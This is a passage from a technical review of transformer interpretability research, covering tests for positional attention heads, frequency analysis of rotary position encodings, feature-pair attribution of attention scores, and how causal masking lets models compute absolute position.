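Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, tests whether a head's average attention pattern depends only on the offset between tokens. If it does, each diagonal of the pattern holds one repeated number, such as the attention every token gives to the token before it. Shifting the rows and columns by the same amount then leaves the pattern unchanged.

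The test averages a head's pattern over four texts of 64 tokens and then averages the result with its mirror image, which gives a symmetric matrix $R$. A matrix $\pi_g$ shifts all positions by $g$ places, and positions that fall off one end come back at the other. The difference between shifting the rows and shifting the columns measures how far the pattern is from depending only on offset:

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{\lVert\pi_gR-R\pi_g\rVert}{\lVert\pi_g\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert}$$

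Here $G$ is the set of shifts, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Thornton divides the formula's value by its value for a random matrix, so a result of 1 means no more regularity than chance. Heads below 0.5 count as positional, heads above 0.9 as content heads, and the few in between as mixed. Thornton also repeats the test with shifts by whole blocks of tokens and keeps the lowest result.

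Over the full set of shifts, only a head that always attends to the current token can reach a perfect result of zero. The causal mask forces the first token to attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so the diagonal is constant only if every other token does the same. Even an exact previous-token head therefore cannot reach zero.

Thornton applied the test to eleven models:

| Model | Encoding | Causal mask | Positional heads | Share |
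|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | Learned vectors | Yes | 5 of 72 | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | Learned vectors | Yes | 7 of 144 | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Learned vectors | Yes | 4 of 384 | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned vectors | Yes | 11 of 720 | 1.5% |
| OPT-125m | Learned vectors | Yes | 2 of 144 | 1.4% |
| Pythia-70m | RoPE | Yes | 2 of 48 | 4.2% |
| Pythia-160m | RoPE | Yes | 3 of 144 | 2.1% |
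| Phi-3-mini | RoPE | Yes | 2 of 1,024 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | Yes | 10 of 208 | 4.8% |
| BERT-base | Learned vectors | No | 11 of 144 | 7.6% |
| ModernBERT | RoPE | No | 37 of 264 | 14.0% |

The most regular head in any of these models was head 5.4 of Gemma 2, with a value of 0.049. But the counts do not show that rotary encoding produces more positional heads. GPT-2 Small and OPT-125m have the same encoding and the same number of heads, yet GPT-2 Small has seven positional heads and OPT-125m has two. GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 have different encodings but almost the same share of positional heads. Among rotary models with a causal mask, that share varies from 0.2% to 4.8%.

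BERT and ModernBERT, in which tokens can also attend to later ones, have the two highest shares. BERT uses learned position vectors and ModernBERT uses RoPE, so Thornton attributes their high shares to the lack of a causal mask, not to the encoding. Part of the difference could come from the test itself, since the mask prevents heads in causal models from reaching a perfect value.

The models also differ in training data, size and depth. Wu and colleagues found that training data affects which rotary frequencies a model uses, so two models with identical encodings could develop different heads. To isolate the effect of the encoding, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their encoding scheme and count the heads of each type. The table also includes no T5 or ALiBi models.

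### What replacing a head reveals

A label is more useful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the head. Thornton replaced the attention pattern of each positional head with a fixed one that had a single number for each offset, taken from the head's own average. The head still passed on the values of the tokens it attended to, but it no longer calculated queries or keys. The table gives perplexity on six other texts as a multiple of the original model's, so 1 means no change:

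| Replacement | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional heads, one number per offset | 1.017 | 1.025 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Content heads, even attention | 1.444 | 1.889 | 1.015 | 1.054 |
| Content heads, their own average pattern | 1.015 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.001 |

The first row supports the positional label, because a short list of numbers can replace the whole query-key calculation for these heads. The result does not simply reflect unimportant heads, since deleting a single head from GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by nearly the same amount on average in both classes (2.75% and 2.89%). In Gemma 2, replacing all ten positional heads gave a perplexity ratio of 0.998, while the same replacement for ten content heads raised perplexity by 12.8%.

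The last row casts doubt on the "content" label. It covers the same number of heads, taken from the far end of the content class, and these too could use a fixed attention pattern with almost no loss. A fixed pattern cannot respond to words, so on these texts the selected "content" heads mattered mainly for where they attend on average. Thornton concludes that the two classes differ in how simple the fixed pattern can be. A positional head needs one number per offset, while a content head needs one for every pair of positions.

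Heads that attend mainly to the first token would fit this result. Their pattern depends on absolute position, so it forms a column in the table rather than a diagonal, and a test for dependence on offset classes them as content heads. Under the definitions of Urrutia and colleagues, the same head could count as positional, because its attention stays on the first position even when the later tokens change. A high value on Thornton's test is best read as meaning only that a head's pattern is not a function of offset.

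### Borderline heads and changing texts

Any cutoff leaves some heads close to it. In GPT-2 Small, head 0.4 has a value of 0.467, just inside the positional class. Replacing the six other positional heads raises perplexity by 0.3%, and replacing head 0.4 as well adds the remaining 2.2%. When Thornton trained the model further on Wikipedia text, the other six stayed in the class, while head 0.4 left it after two passes through the data and ended at 0.541. DistilGPT-2, built from alternate layers of GPT-2 Small, kept the same positional heads in the corresponding layers, except for head 0.4.

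Using other texts and lengths also changed the number of positional heads in GPT-2 Small, from 7 to 3, 4 or 5. Head 0.1 was positional every time, with values between 0.13 and 0.16. Thornton attributes the variation to heads near the cutoff and names two of them, but at least four heads must have changed class for the count to fall from 7 to 3. A count from a single set of texts is therefore uncertain by several heads, which is as large as most of the differences between models in the table.

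Averaging can also hide variation between texts. Suppose a head attends to the previous token in half of the texts and to the token two back in the other half, depending on the words. Its average pattern has 0.5 on each of two diagonals and looks regular, although the head never splits its attention that way. The replacement experiment can help catch this error, because replacing the head's attention with a fixed half-and-half pattern should harm the model's performance.

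Different definitions also select different heads. Six of the seven positional heads in GPT-2 Small are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 4.7 and 4.11. Head 4.11 is a well-known previous-token head, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks it first among the heads whose output affects the keys of each induction head. But at most one of the other two main previous-token heads, 2.2 and 3.3, can be in the class, since only one of the seven is unlisted. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses "positional" for heads 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7, none of which is among the six. The two lists can both be right, because this paper's criterion is whether a head's output for a given kind of token varies with the token's position, not where the head attends.

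### Measuring frequencies

Other researchers use tools from signal processing to describe how heads use position. One such tool is the spectrum, which shows the strength of each regular wave that makes up a series of numbers. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy* (Oka and Hanafusa, 2026) uses spectra to study individual planes. Its measure, frequency entropy, is low when a few waves dominate the spectrum and high when many contribute equally.

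岡, 花房 and colleagues (2026) describe the calculation in Japanese in *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明*. For each plane, they record the length of the query arrow at each of 4,096 tokens, compute the spectrum of these lengths and take its entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the measure, which uses overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, picks out planes whose query arrows stay long. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) calls these planes frequency bands. The other version, which uses the whole text, picks out planes whose arrows grow and shrink in a regular rhythm.

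In Llama 4 Scout, which has both rotary and NoPE layers, the rhythm appeared only in the rotary layers, and the NoPE layers had more bands. The rhythm is not a general feature of RoPE, because Gemma 2 did not show it. Weakening the planes in the bands made predictions worse, but weakening the rhythmic planes to a tenth of their size, along with other planes the measure marked as unimportant, barely changed accuracy on three benchmarks.

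The bands appeared at different speeds in different layers, and 岡 and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether fast or slow planes matter more. But the measure leaves out too much to sort heads. It uses the lengths of the queries, which rotation does not change, and does not show which tokens a head attends to.

In *Beyond Position*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) apply similar tools to attention weights. A wavelet is a short wave with a particular width and location, so wavelets can describe where a pattern changes and how abruptly. Across 500 Wikipedia texts, the researchers find that the heads of rotary models divide into local and global ones, which they compare to a set of wavelets of different widths. They conclude that this organisation is distinctive of RoPE.

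The paper's main evidence is how much a head's wavelet description changes when half the tokens are removed. The change was 0.038 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.141 for GPT-2, 0.507 for BERT and 0.627 for a version of T5. These released models differ in much more than their position encoding. The paper also lists GPT-2 as having no position encoding, although it adds learned position vectors. For the fully trained Pythia 6.9B, a rotary model, the paper gives two incompatible values: 0.062 in a comparison of model sizes and 0.740 in an account of training. If the second is correct, that model is more sensitive to removing tokens than T5.

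Ruscio and colleagues also report that heads with sharply focused attention tend to have a broad spectrum, which they take as a sign that the models have learned an optimal trade-off. But any narrow peak has a broad spectrum, whatever produced it, and the three models without RoPE showed the same relationship. The division into local and global heads plausibly describes rotary models, but the claim that only RoPE produces it remains untested.

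### Predicting a head's type from its weights

Labels based on attention patterns vary with the text, so a measure that needs no text would be useful. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes one for rotary models. The measure, called $\rho$, compares a head's matching matrix at various offsets $n$ with the offset-0 matrix $M$. It is the average squared size of the difference, relative to $M$:

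$$\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{n\in D}\frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top}(R_{-n}-I)W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top}W_K\rVert^2},\qquad D=\{1,2,4,8,\dots\}$$

Each offset is twice the previous one, up to the model's maximum text length, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores cannot depend on any of these offsets, whatever the text.

For a head with a single plane whose two rows in the query matrix are equally long and at right angles, each term in the average is $2-2\cos(n\theta)$. A plane that turns by one radian per token gives 0.92 at offset 1 and 3.31 at offset 4. A plane that turns by 0.0002 radians per token gives 0.04 even at offset 1,024. A low $\rho$ therefore means that most of the head's matching takes place in slow planes.

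Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head on repeated random text:

| Model | Rank correlation | The ten strongest induction heads are in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | the lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

Induction heads match content, often over long distances, so they should depend little on rotation, and the correlations support this. A low value narrows the search for induction heads but does not identify them, because many other heads with similarly low values do something else.

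The evidence about heads with a high $\rho$ is weaker. Bento did not check whether these heads have positional patterns. A second experiment applied YaRN, which adjusts the rotations for longer texts, to Mistral-7B. Applying it to every head raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest $\rho$ raised perplexity to 12.92. But changing half the heads would probably do less damage than changing all of them, whatever their $\rho$, and the experiment did not include a randomly chosen half for comparison.

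Bento describes $\rho$ as measuring what a head can do with position, not what it does on a given text. The measure also counts every direction in the residual stream equally, including directions that real inputs rarely use. A previous-token head built on one constant direction, like the one Wendler constructed, could have most of its weights in directions that don't affect its behaviour.

The measure has no direct counterpart in GPT-2, where the matching matrix is the same at every offset. Even in a rotary model, it captures only the effect of rotation, so a head with a $\rho$ of zero could still use position information in the residual stream.

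## Explaining a score by the features that produce it

Sorting heads into positional and content heads describes where their attention goes, but not which properties of two tokens made the score between them high. To find these properties, researchers split the vectors that enter a head into labelled parts and calculate how much each pair of parts adds to the score. Several methods for doing this assume a head has one fixed query-key matrix, but a rotary head has a different one for every offset.

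### Learned features

Single coordinates of the residual stream rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train an extra network, a sparse autoencoder, to find directions that do. The autoencoder rebuilds each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for inaccurate copies and for using many directions at once. The directions are the features, and researchers label each one by reading texts in which it is active. The vector at "Sally", for example, might contain the features "first name" and "name of an aunt or uncle". In symbols,

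$$x=\beta+\sum_a z_a f_a+\varepsilon$$

Here $f_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $z_a$ is its activation, which is zero for most features at any given token. The constant $\beta$ is the same for all tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the vector that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

### QK attribution

In plain attention, the score is $x_i^{\top}Mx_j$, with $M=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and without the constant $\sqrt d$. QK attribution, the method of Kamath and colleagues, replaces both residual vectors with their feature sums and multiplies out the product:

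$$x_i^{\top}Mx_j=\sum_{a,b}z_a^{(i)}z_b^{(j)}\,f_a^{\top}Mf_b+\text{terms that contain }\beta\text{ or }\varepsilon$$

The terms add up to the whole score, so an analyst can sort them by size and read the labels of the largest. The constant terms can be informative too. In some heads that pick the answer to a multiple-choice question, the constant part of the query matches a "correct answer" feature in the key, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the attending token is.

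The method explains two steps in the "Aunt Sally" example. Before the match on names of aunts and uncles, "Sally" has to receive the information that it follows "Aunt". In the heads that move this information, the largest terms pair a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede a name, which also responds to "Mr."

To test the match on names, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried most of the effect from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They reduced the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" only where those heads calculate their scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally", which is therefore good evidence that these features direct the attention. They had to change so many heads probably because others compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all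 other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows how word order can become a feature. At the second "Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and the aunt-and-uncle features match separately. An earlier head must have written "token after 'Mary'" into the vector at "Sue". The later head can then find "Sue" without measuring distance, so explaining how the model uses position requires explaining the earlier head.

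The attribution for that earlier step has no positional term. Kamath and colleagues call the head that moves "Aunt" to "Sally" a previous-token head, but the match they report is between a first name and a title. They note that if a text mentioned several names with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title. The match between the two features does not determine which title is the most recent, because it is equally good for every title. They leave this role of position to later work.

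Attributions for single examples also don't establish a general rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired "1" with the three-digit ending, as expected if the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

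### A curve for each pair of features

Under RoPE, the matrix between the two features depends on the offset $n$, so a feature pair has a curve instead of a single number:

$$w_{ab}(n)=f_a^{\top}W_Q^{\top}R_{-n}W_Kf_b=\sum_m r_m\cos(\varphi_m-n\theta_m)$$

For whole tokens, the text determines each wave's height $r_m$ and angle $\varphi_m$. A pair of features produces the same kind of waves, but the weights fix their heights and angles. The pair contributes $z_az_b\,w_{ab}(n)$ to the score, so the activations $z_a$ and $z_b$ scale the curve $w_{ab}(n)$ without changing its shape.

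Suppose "Sally" attends to earlier words in "Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally". The query has the feature "first name", and the keys of "Aunt" and "Uncle" have the features "title" and "family word". All activations are 1. The pair "first name" and "title" uses a plane that turns by one radian per token, with a height of 4 and a peak one token back. The pair "first name" and "family word" uses a plane that turns by 0.01 radians per token, with a height of 2 and a peak at offset 0.

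| Feature pair | Offset 0 | "Aunt", 1 back | "Uncle", 4 back | Same features, 100 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "first name" with "title" | 2.16 | 4.00 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| "first name" with "family word" | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| Score | 4.16 | 6.00 | −1.96 | 1.24 |

A formula without rotation uses the offset-0 column for every token, so it gives "Aunt" and "Uncle" the same score. The curves show why the head gives the nearer title a higher score. They also show that the title pair's contribution changes sign with distance, while the family-word pair contributes almost the same amount at both words.

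For a single pair of tokens, this extension adds almost no work. The offset is known, so the analyst uses the matrix for that offset and gets one number per feature pair, as before. A rule that holds at all distances requires far more numbers. A dictionary of 16,000 features has 256 million possible pairs in each head. In a head with 128 planes, each pair needs 256 numbers (a height and an angle for every plane), which makes about 65 billion numbers in total. Luger and colleagues use a dictionary of ten million features, which has 100 trillion pairs, even before counting the numbers needed to describe each pair's curve.

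Interpreting the curves is harder than storing them, because a computer can work out any curve on demand from the two features' query and key vectors. A list sorted by size has a different order at each offset, and a short description such as "first names attend to titles" has to include the distances at which it is true.

T5 and ALiBi avoid this problem because they need only one number per feature pair and one positional curve for the whole head. GPT-2 also needs only one number per pair, because position is already in the residual stream, but the autoencoder then has to represent position with features. A commenter on *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* suspected that this makes position harder to interpret, and noted that it is easy to treat position separately in rotary models. RoPE keeps position vectors out of the dictionary, but makes the effect of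 each feature pair depend on distance.

Training may simplify the curves. In a small experiment in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a rotary head after training used slow planes for the feature matches that had to hold at any distance and a fast plane for the one that depended on position. If features in large models divide in the same way, many pairs will have nearly flat curves that a single number describes well over ordinary distances. However, each feature's role was fixed in advance in this experiment, and features in real text may need something in between.

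### Methods that leave out or average the rotation

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates feature-pair tables from the weights of models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Both models use RoPE, but each table entry is the dot product of the two features' query and key vectors without rotation, so it corresponds to the offset-0 column in the example. The entries are good approximations for pairs that mostly use slow planes, but for pairs in fast planes even the sign can be wrong. The tables don't show whether a pair uses slow or fast planes.

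Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no autoencoder. They choose a property in advance and compare queries and keys that match in that property with ones that don't:

$$\Delta C=\mathrm{mean}\bigl[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{match}\bigr]-\mathrm{mean}\bigl[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\bigr]$$

If everything else is the same on average, it cancels in $\Delta C$, and the main directions that remain are the ones the head uses to match that property. In artificial tasks with known properties, the method found the correct number of directions as long as the head had enough coordinates to represent the properties separately.

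The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B 2,000 prompts that listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, then asked for those in one category. In the heads that picked out the right items, one direction was enough to capture each of five categories. Swapping the category parts of two keys moved far more attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it than swapping random directions did, but some attention stayed on the original item.

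Another set of prompts paired nine objects with nine boxes and asked which box held a given object. The heads matched the object's identity, using nine or ten directions, and its place in the list, using two or three. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention. When Lee and colleagues divided individual scores between these two properties, part of each score remained unexplained.

Their formulas contain no rotation, and they don't specify whether they recorded queries and keys before or after RoPE rotated them. If they recorded them before, the method ignores rotation, and the directions describe how well two tokens would match at offset 0. If they recorded them after, averaging over items at different distances removes much of the contribution from fast planes. For example, over offsets from 20 to 60, a wave that turns by one radian per token averages at most about 5% of its height,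 while a wave that turns by 0.001 radians per token keeps more than 99%. The swaps show that the directions affect attention at the distances in the test prompts, but the results don't show how a match changes with distance in either case.

### Folding the rotation into the tokens

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, take the parts of the score from the head's own matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

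$$M=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}$$

Each part is the amount of direction $u_k$ in the attending token, times the amount of direction $v_k$ in the attended token, times a strength $\sigma_k$. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such parts. For a given pair of tokens, 20 or fewer parts usually accounted for the score, and often two or three did. The researchers discard the largest set of parts whose contributions sum to zero or less, which may include large parts that cancel each other. GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the residual stream, so its scores involve no rotation.

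Their next method, attention-causal communication, traces which earlier components wrote the information that made a head attend to a token. For rotary models, it used a separate matrix for each offset. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, returned to a single matrix in a successor called ACC++. They rotate the token vectors before applying the matrix:

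$$\tilde x_i=W_Q^{+}R_iW_Q\,x_i,\qquad \tilde x_j=W_K^{+}R_jW_K\,x_j,\qquad s_{ij}=\tilde x_i^{\top}M\,\tilde x_j$$

The pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ lets the analyst choose an input that produces the rotated query or key. The result is exact if the query and key matrices have full rank. The researchers checked that this was numerically safe in their models, so ACC++ models rotation fully.

Algebraically, using a single matrix has a drawback. The score depends only on the offset between the tokens, but its division among the singular directions depends on their positions in the text. Suppose a head has one plane that turns by one radian per token, its query matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and its key matrix doubles the first coordinate. A token with the vector (1, 0) has a score of 2 with itself. At position 0, the whole score comes from the first singular direction. By position 11, the vectors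 have made almost exactly one and three-quarter turns. The score is still 2, but practically all of it comes from the second direction.

With a separate matrix for each offset, the score is divided among features in the same way when both tokens shift together, but the directions differ between offsets. A label for a direction in a plane that rotates quickly may apply only at some positions or distances.

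Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals in their traces, where a signal is one component's output along one singular direction. They counted a description as interpretable if a second test could match it to the right texts more often than chance. By this measure, 63% of the descriptions were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Pythia and Gemma 2 use rotary encodings, and their lower shares would be expected if rotation spread a feature over several directions. But Gemma 2 is more than ten times larger than the other two models, and all three were trained differently, so the comparison cannot show that rotation was the cause.

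### Curves in a trained model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights instead of the residual stream. Their training procedure breaks each weight matrix into simple pieces, so that the model needs only a few of them on any given text and still works when any combination of the others is removed. They then use RoPE's rotation matrix to calculate how strongly each query piece matches each key piece at every offset, which gives a curve over offsets for every pair.

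They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The attention layer they studied most closely used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces. This gives 720 curves per head, far fewer to examine than the 256 million pairs from a dictionary of 16,000 features.

One pair produces previous-token attention. The model uses the pair's query piece on 96.7% of tokens and its key piece on 99.8%, so the pair hardly depends on the words. This resembles the constant direction in Wendler's hand-built head. In several heads at once, the match is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative further back. Removing the pair's contribution from the scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it. Removing the query piece altogether also greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

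The same query piece has a different curve with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and a few common words such as "the" and "and", so the attended token determines which curve applies. This match is strongest at larger offsets. One head can attend to a punctuation mark many tokens back, while others attend only to nearby ones. A T5 or ALiBi head has only one positional curve for all words, so its bias could not express both.

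Other pairs have flat curves and depend only on which words are present. A rotary layer can therefore have a readable explanation even though its formula has no separate positional part, if the number of pairs is small. The evidence comes from one small model, though. The pieces also usually span several heads, so the explanation describes the layer's behaviour more than that of any single head.

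### Why explaining a score does not explain the pattern

Even a complete account of one score leaves the attention weight unexplained, because softmax makes the tokens compete. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}}=e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{il}}$$

In "Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally", the family-word pair contributes a third of the score for "Aunt". It adds the same amount to the score for "Uncle", so it doesn't affect which of the two gets more attention. The title pair accounts for the entire score difference of 7.96, which gives "Aunt" nearly 3,000 times the weight of "Uncle". A large term in an attribution list can therefore be irrelevant to the choice between two tokens. Under RoPE, the comparison must also include distance, because two tokens with identical features can get different scores.

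Competition can also create rules that can't be seen in any single score. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present, and otherwise to another, just by scoring the first kind higher. Suppose the preferred kind scores 8, the fallback scores 5 and 20 other tokens score 0. The fallback gets 88% of the attention when the preferred token is absent but only 5% when it is present, although the fallback's score and every term in its attribution are the same in both cases. Luger and colleagues leave open how often real heads do this, and they would miss such a rule because they have studied only one query and one key at a time.

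ACC++ estimates how much each signal affects the attention weight after softmax, including through the scores of competing tokens. It then removes the most influential signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. On a task in which the model must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence, ACC++ reduced the average trace for Gemma 2 2B from 7,086 connections to 215. Accounting for softmax is not the only reason for this reduction, because ACC++ also defines its candidate signals more narrowly than the earlier method.

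*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a way to shorten the feature-pair table. The method learns which pairs it can delete while still reproducing the head's attention pattern after softmax. Training can remove a pair that raises all scores equally, because it has no effect on that pattern. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead uses verbal rules to describe how words compete for attention. Some rules list words that trigger an output, while "absence" rules list words that must not appear, because they would draw attention away.

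## Position information that bypasses the encoding

For a fixed query and key, RoPE makes the attention score depend on position only through the offset between the two tokens. After the first layer, however, the query and key may themselves vary with position. Earlier layers can compute a token's absolute position and write it into the residual stream, from which later heads form their queries and keys, so the scores of those heads can depend on absolute position. The causal mask makes this computation possible, as does a special token at the start of the text.

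### How the causal mask reveals position

Suppose a head attends equally to every token the mask allows. A rotary head can do this if its queries are close to zero, because all its scores are then nearly equal. If the value is 1 for the first token and 0 for every other token, the output at position $n$ is

$$o_n=\frac{1}{n}\cdot 1+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 0=\frac{1}{n}$$

The output is 0.5 at position 2, 0.1 at position 10 and 0.01 at position 100. The head writes this number into the residual stream, where later layers can use it as a measure of position.

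The head has to recognise the first token, which is easy in models that begin every text with the same start token. Because of the mask, that token attends only to itself, so the rest of the text cannot affect its vector. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) ran eight prompts through Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B and found that the vector at the first position was identical across prompts in every layer they measured. In the layers where it was longest, it was about 14 times as long as typical vectors later in the text.

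Models can also recognise the first position without a start token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this ability to a two-block subnetwork that relies on the structure of causal attention rather than the meaning of any token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token to the 16th position and found that both it and the new first token received unusually high attention.

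The signal $1/n$ becomes less useful as the text gets longer. It changes by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. A later head would have to multiply that difference by a million to change a score by one point. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also objects that telling neighbouring positions apart requires weights that grow rapidly with the length of the text.

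The mask also affects scores in a way that needs no recognisable first token or learned weights. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified transformer with no weight matrices or position encoding. If the inputs are four unrelated vectors of length 1, the fourth token's second-layer scores for the first three are 0.116, 0.133 and 0.145. The nearest token scores highest because of normalisation. Earlier tokens average over fewer vectors, so their own vectors are longer and normalisation shrinks them more.

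Across several layers, however, the mask favours early tokens, according to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. With three tokens and equal attention, the third token's output after one layer contains a third of each token. After two layers, it contains 61% of the first token, 28% of the second and 11% of the third, because the second token's vector already includes part of the first. Early tokens can therefore strongly influence the final output even when one layer's scores favour nearby tokens.

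### What models learn without an encoding

The first evidence that trained models use the mask this way came from NoPE models. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the largest size, perplexity was 13.10 without an encoding, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi.

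Haviv and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that predict a token's position from its residual vector. At the first layer, the predictions were no better than chance. Position became readable within four layers, and by the middle of the model the probes were about as accurate as those for a model with learned position vectors. Their predictions became less precise further into the text, as one would expect from a signal like $1/n$.

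Shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen token raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. The model therefore relies on word order, though this test does not show that it needs absolute position. Models that fill in blanks have no causal mask, and they failed without an encoding, with a perplexity of 147 compared with about 4 for models with one. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before each position.

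*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a NoPE model can recover absolute position, and that later layers can use it to build a relative encoding. For example, if the query at position $n$ contains $(-n,1)$ and the key at position $m$ contains $(1,m)$, their dot product is $m-n$. The score falls by 1 for each token of distance, as it does with an ALiBi bias of slope 1.

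In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) identified another possible position signal, the similarity between nearby tokens' vectors. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors become similar. For each token, they took pairs of earlier tokens and checked how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. For the token embeddings, it did about half the time, as expected by chance. After one causal layer, it did 97 to 99% of the time in untrained models and 80 to 95% in models trained on small tasks such as reversing a string of digits. In most layers, this similarity predicted position better than the variance signal proposed in earlier research.

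### Absolute position inside rotary models

Kim and colleagues looked for the mask's effect in three rotary models: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the attention scores over 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and subtracted the mean score at each offset. If position affected the scores only through the offset, almost nothing should remain. From the second layer on, differences of up to about one point in either direction remained, compared with typical scores of −10 to 10. A one-point difference multiplies the ratio between two attention weights by 2.7. In a simulation without trained weights, the same kind of pattern appeared only with the mask.

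Ruscio and colleagues measured the effect for each head. They predicted the scores with one free number per offset, then added the absolute positions of both tokens and calculated how much more of the variance this explained. The average gain was between 1.4 and 1.8% in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, but it reached 24% in one Mistral head. The effect was concentrated at the start of the text. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 30% for the first five attending positions and below 1% after position 100. The effect does not come from the way documents usually begin, because random tokens gave about the same result as ordinary text in a smaller Llama model.

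Removing the causal mask from the trained models reduced the average gain to between 9 and 35% of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared to softmax, which divides attention among more tokens at later positions, and the rest to the residual stream. However, they measured scores before softmax was applied, so softmax in the same layer cannot have affected them. The mask more plausibly acts through earlier layers, whose outputs then enter the queries and keys. The size of the remaining part is also uncertain, because the paper reports 12% for Mistral over all heads but 66% on average across layers.

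With the mask removed in Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the start token's embedding reduced the effect at the first five positions by 40%. The start token is therefore one source of absolute position information, but most of the effect that remains without the mask has no identified source.

Models trained without a causal mask contain less information about absolute position. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained six-layer models to fill in blanks. Linear probes explained 6 to 32% of the variance in absolute position in the RoPE model, depending on the layer, compared with up to 99% in the model with added position vectors.

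The encoding also affects how much position information a causal model computes for itself. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Probes predicted position with 47% less error than a constant guess in a NoPE model, 37% less with a T5 bias, and 15% less with HoPE, which, like p-RoPE, rotates only the faster planes. A usable relative signal may make it less necessary for a model to compute absolute position.

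The position signal that the model computes may not work in longer texts. In the intermediate layers of the NoPE model, probes that Hu and colleagues fitted on the first 8,000 positions stayed fairly accurate up to about 16,000 tokens, then got worse towards 32,000. As training continued, position became easier to read within the training length, but the model's accuracy at retrieving information from 128,000-token texts fell from 42% to 1%. Hu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the trained positions, although the two changes could have separate causes.

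### How a protein model recognises the first position

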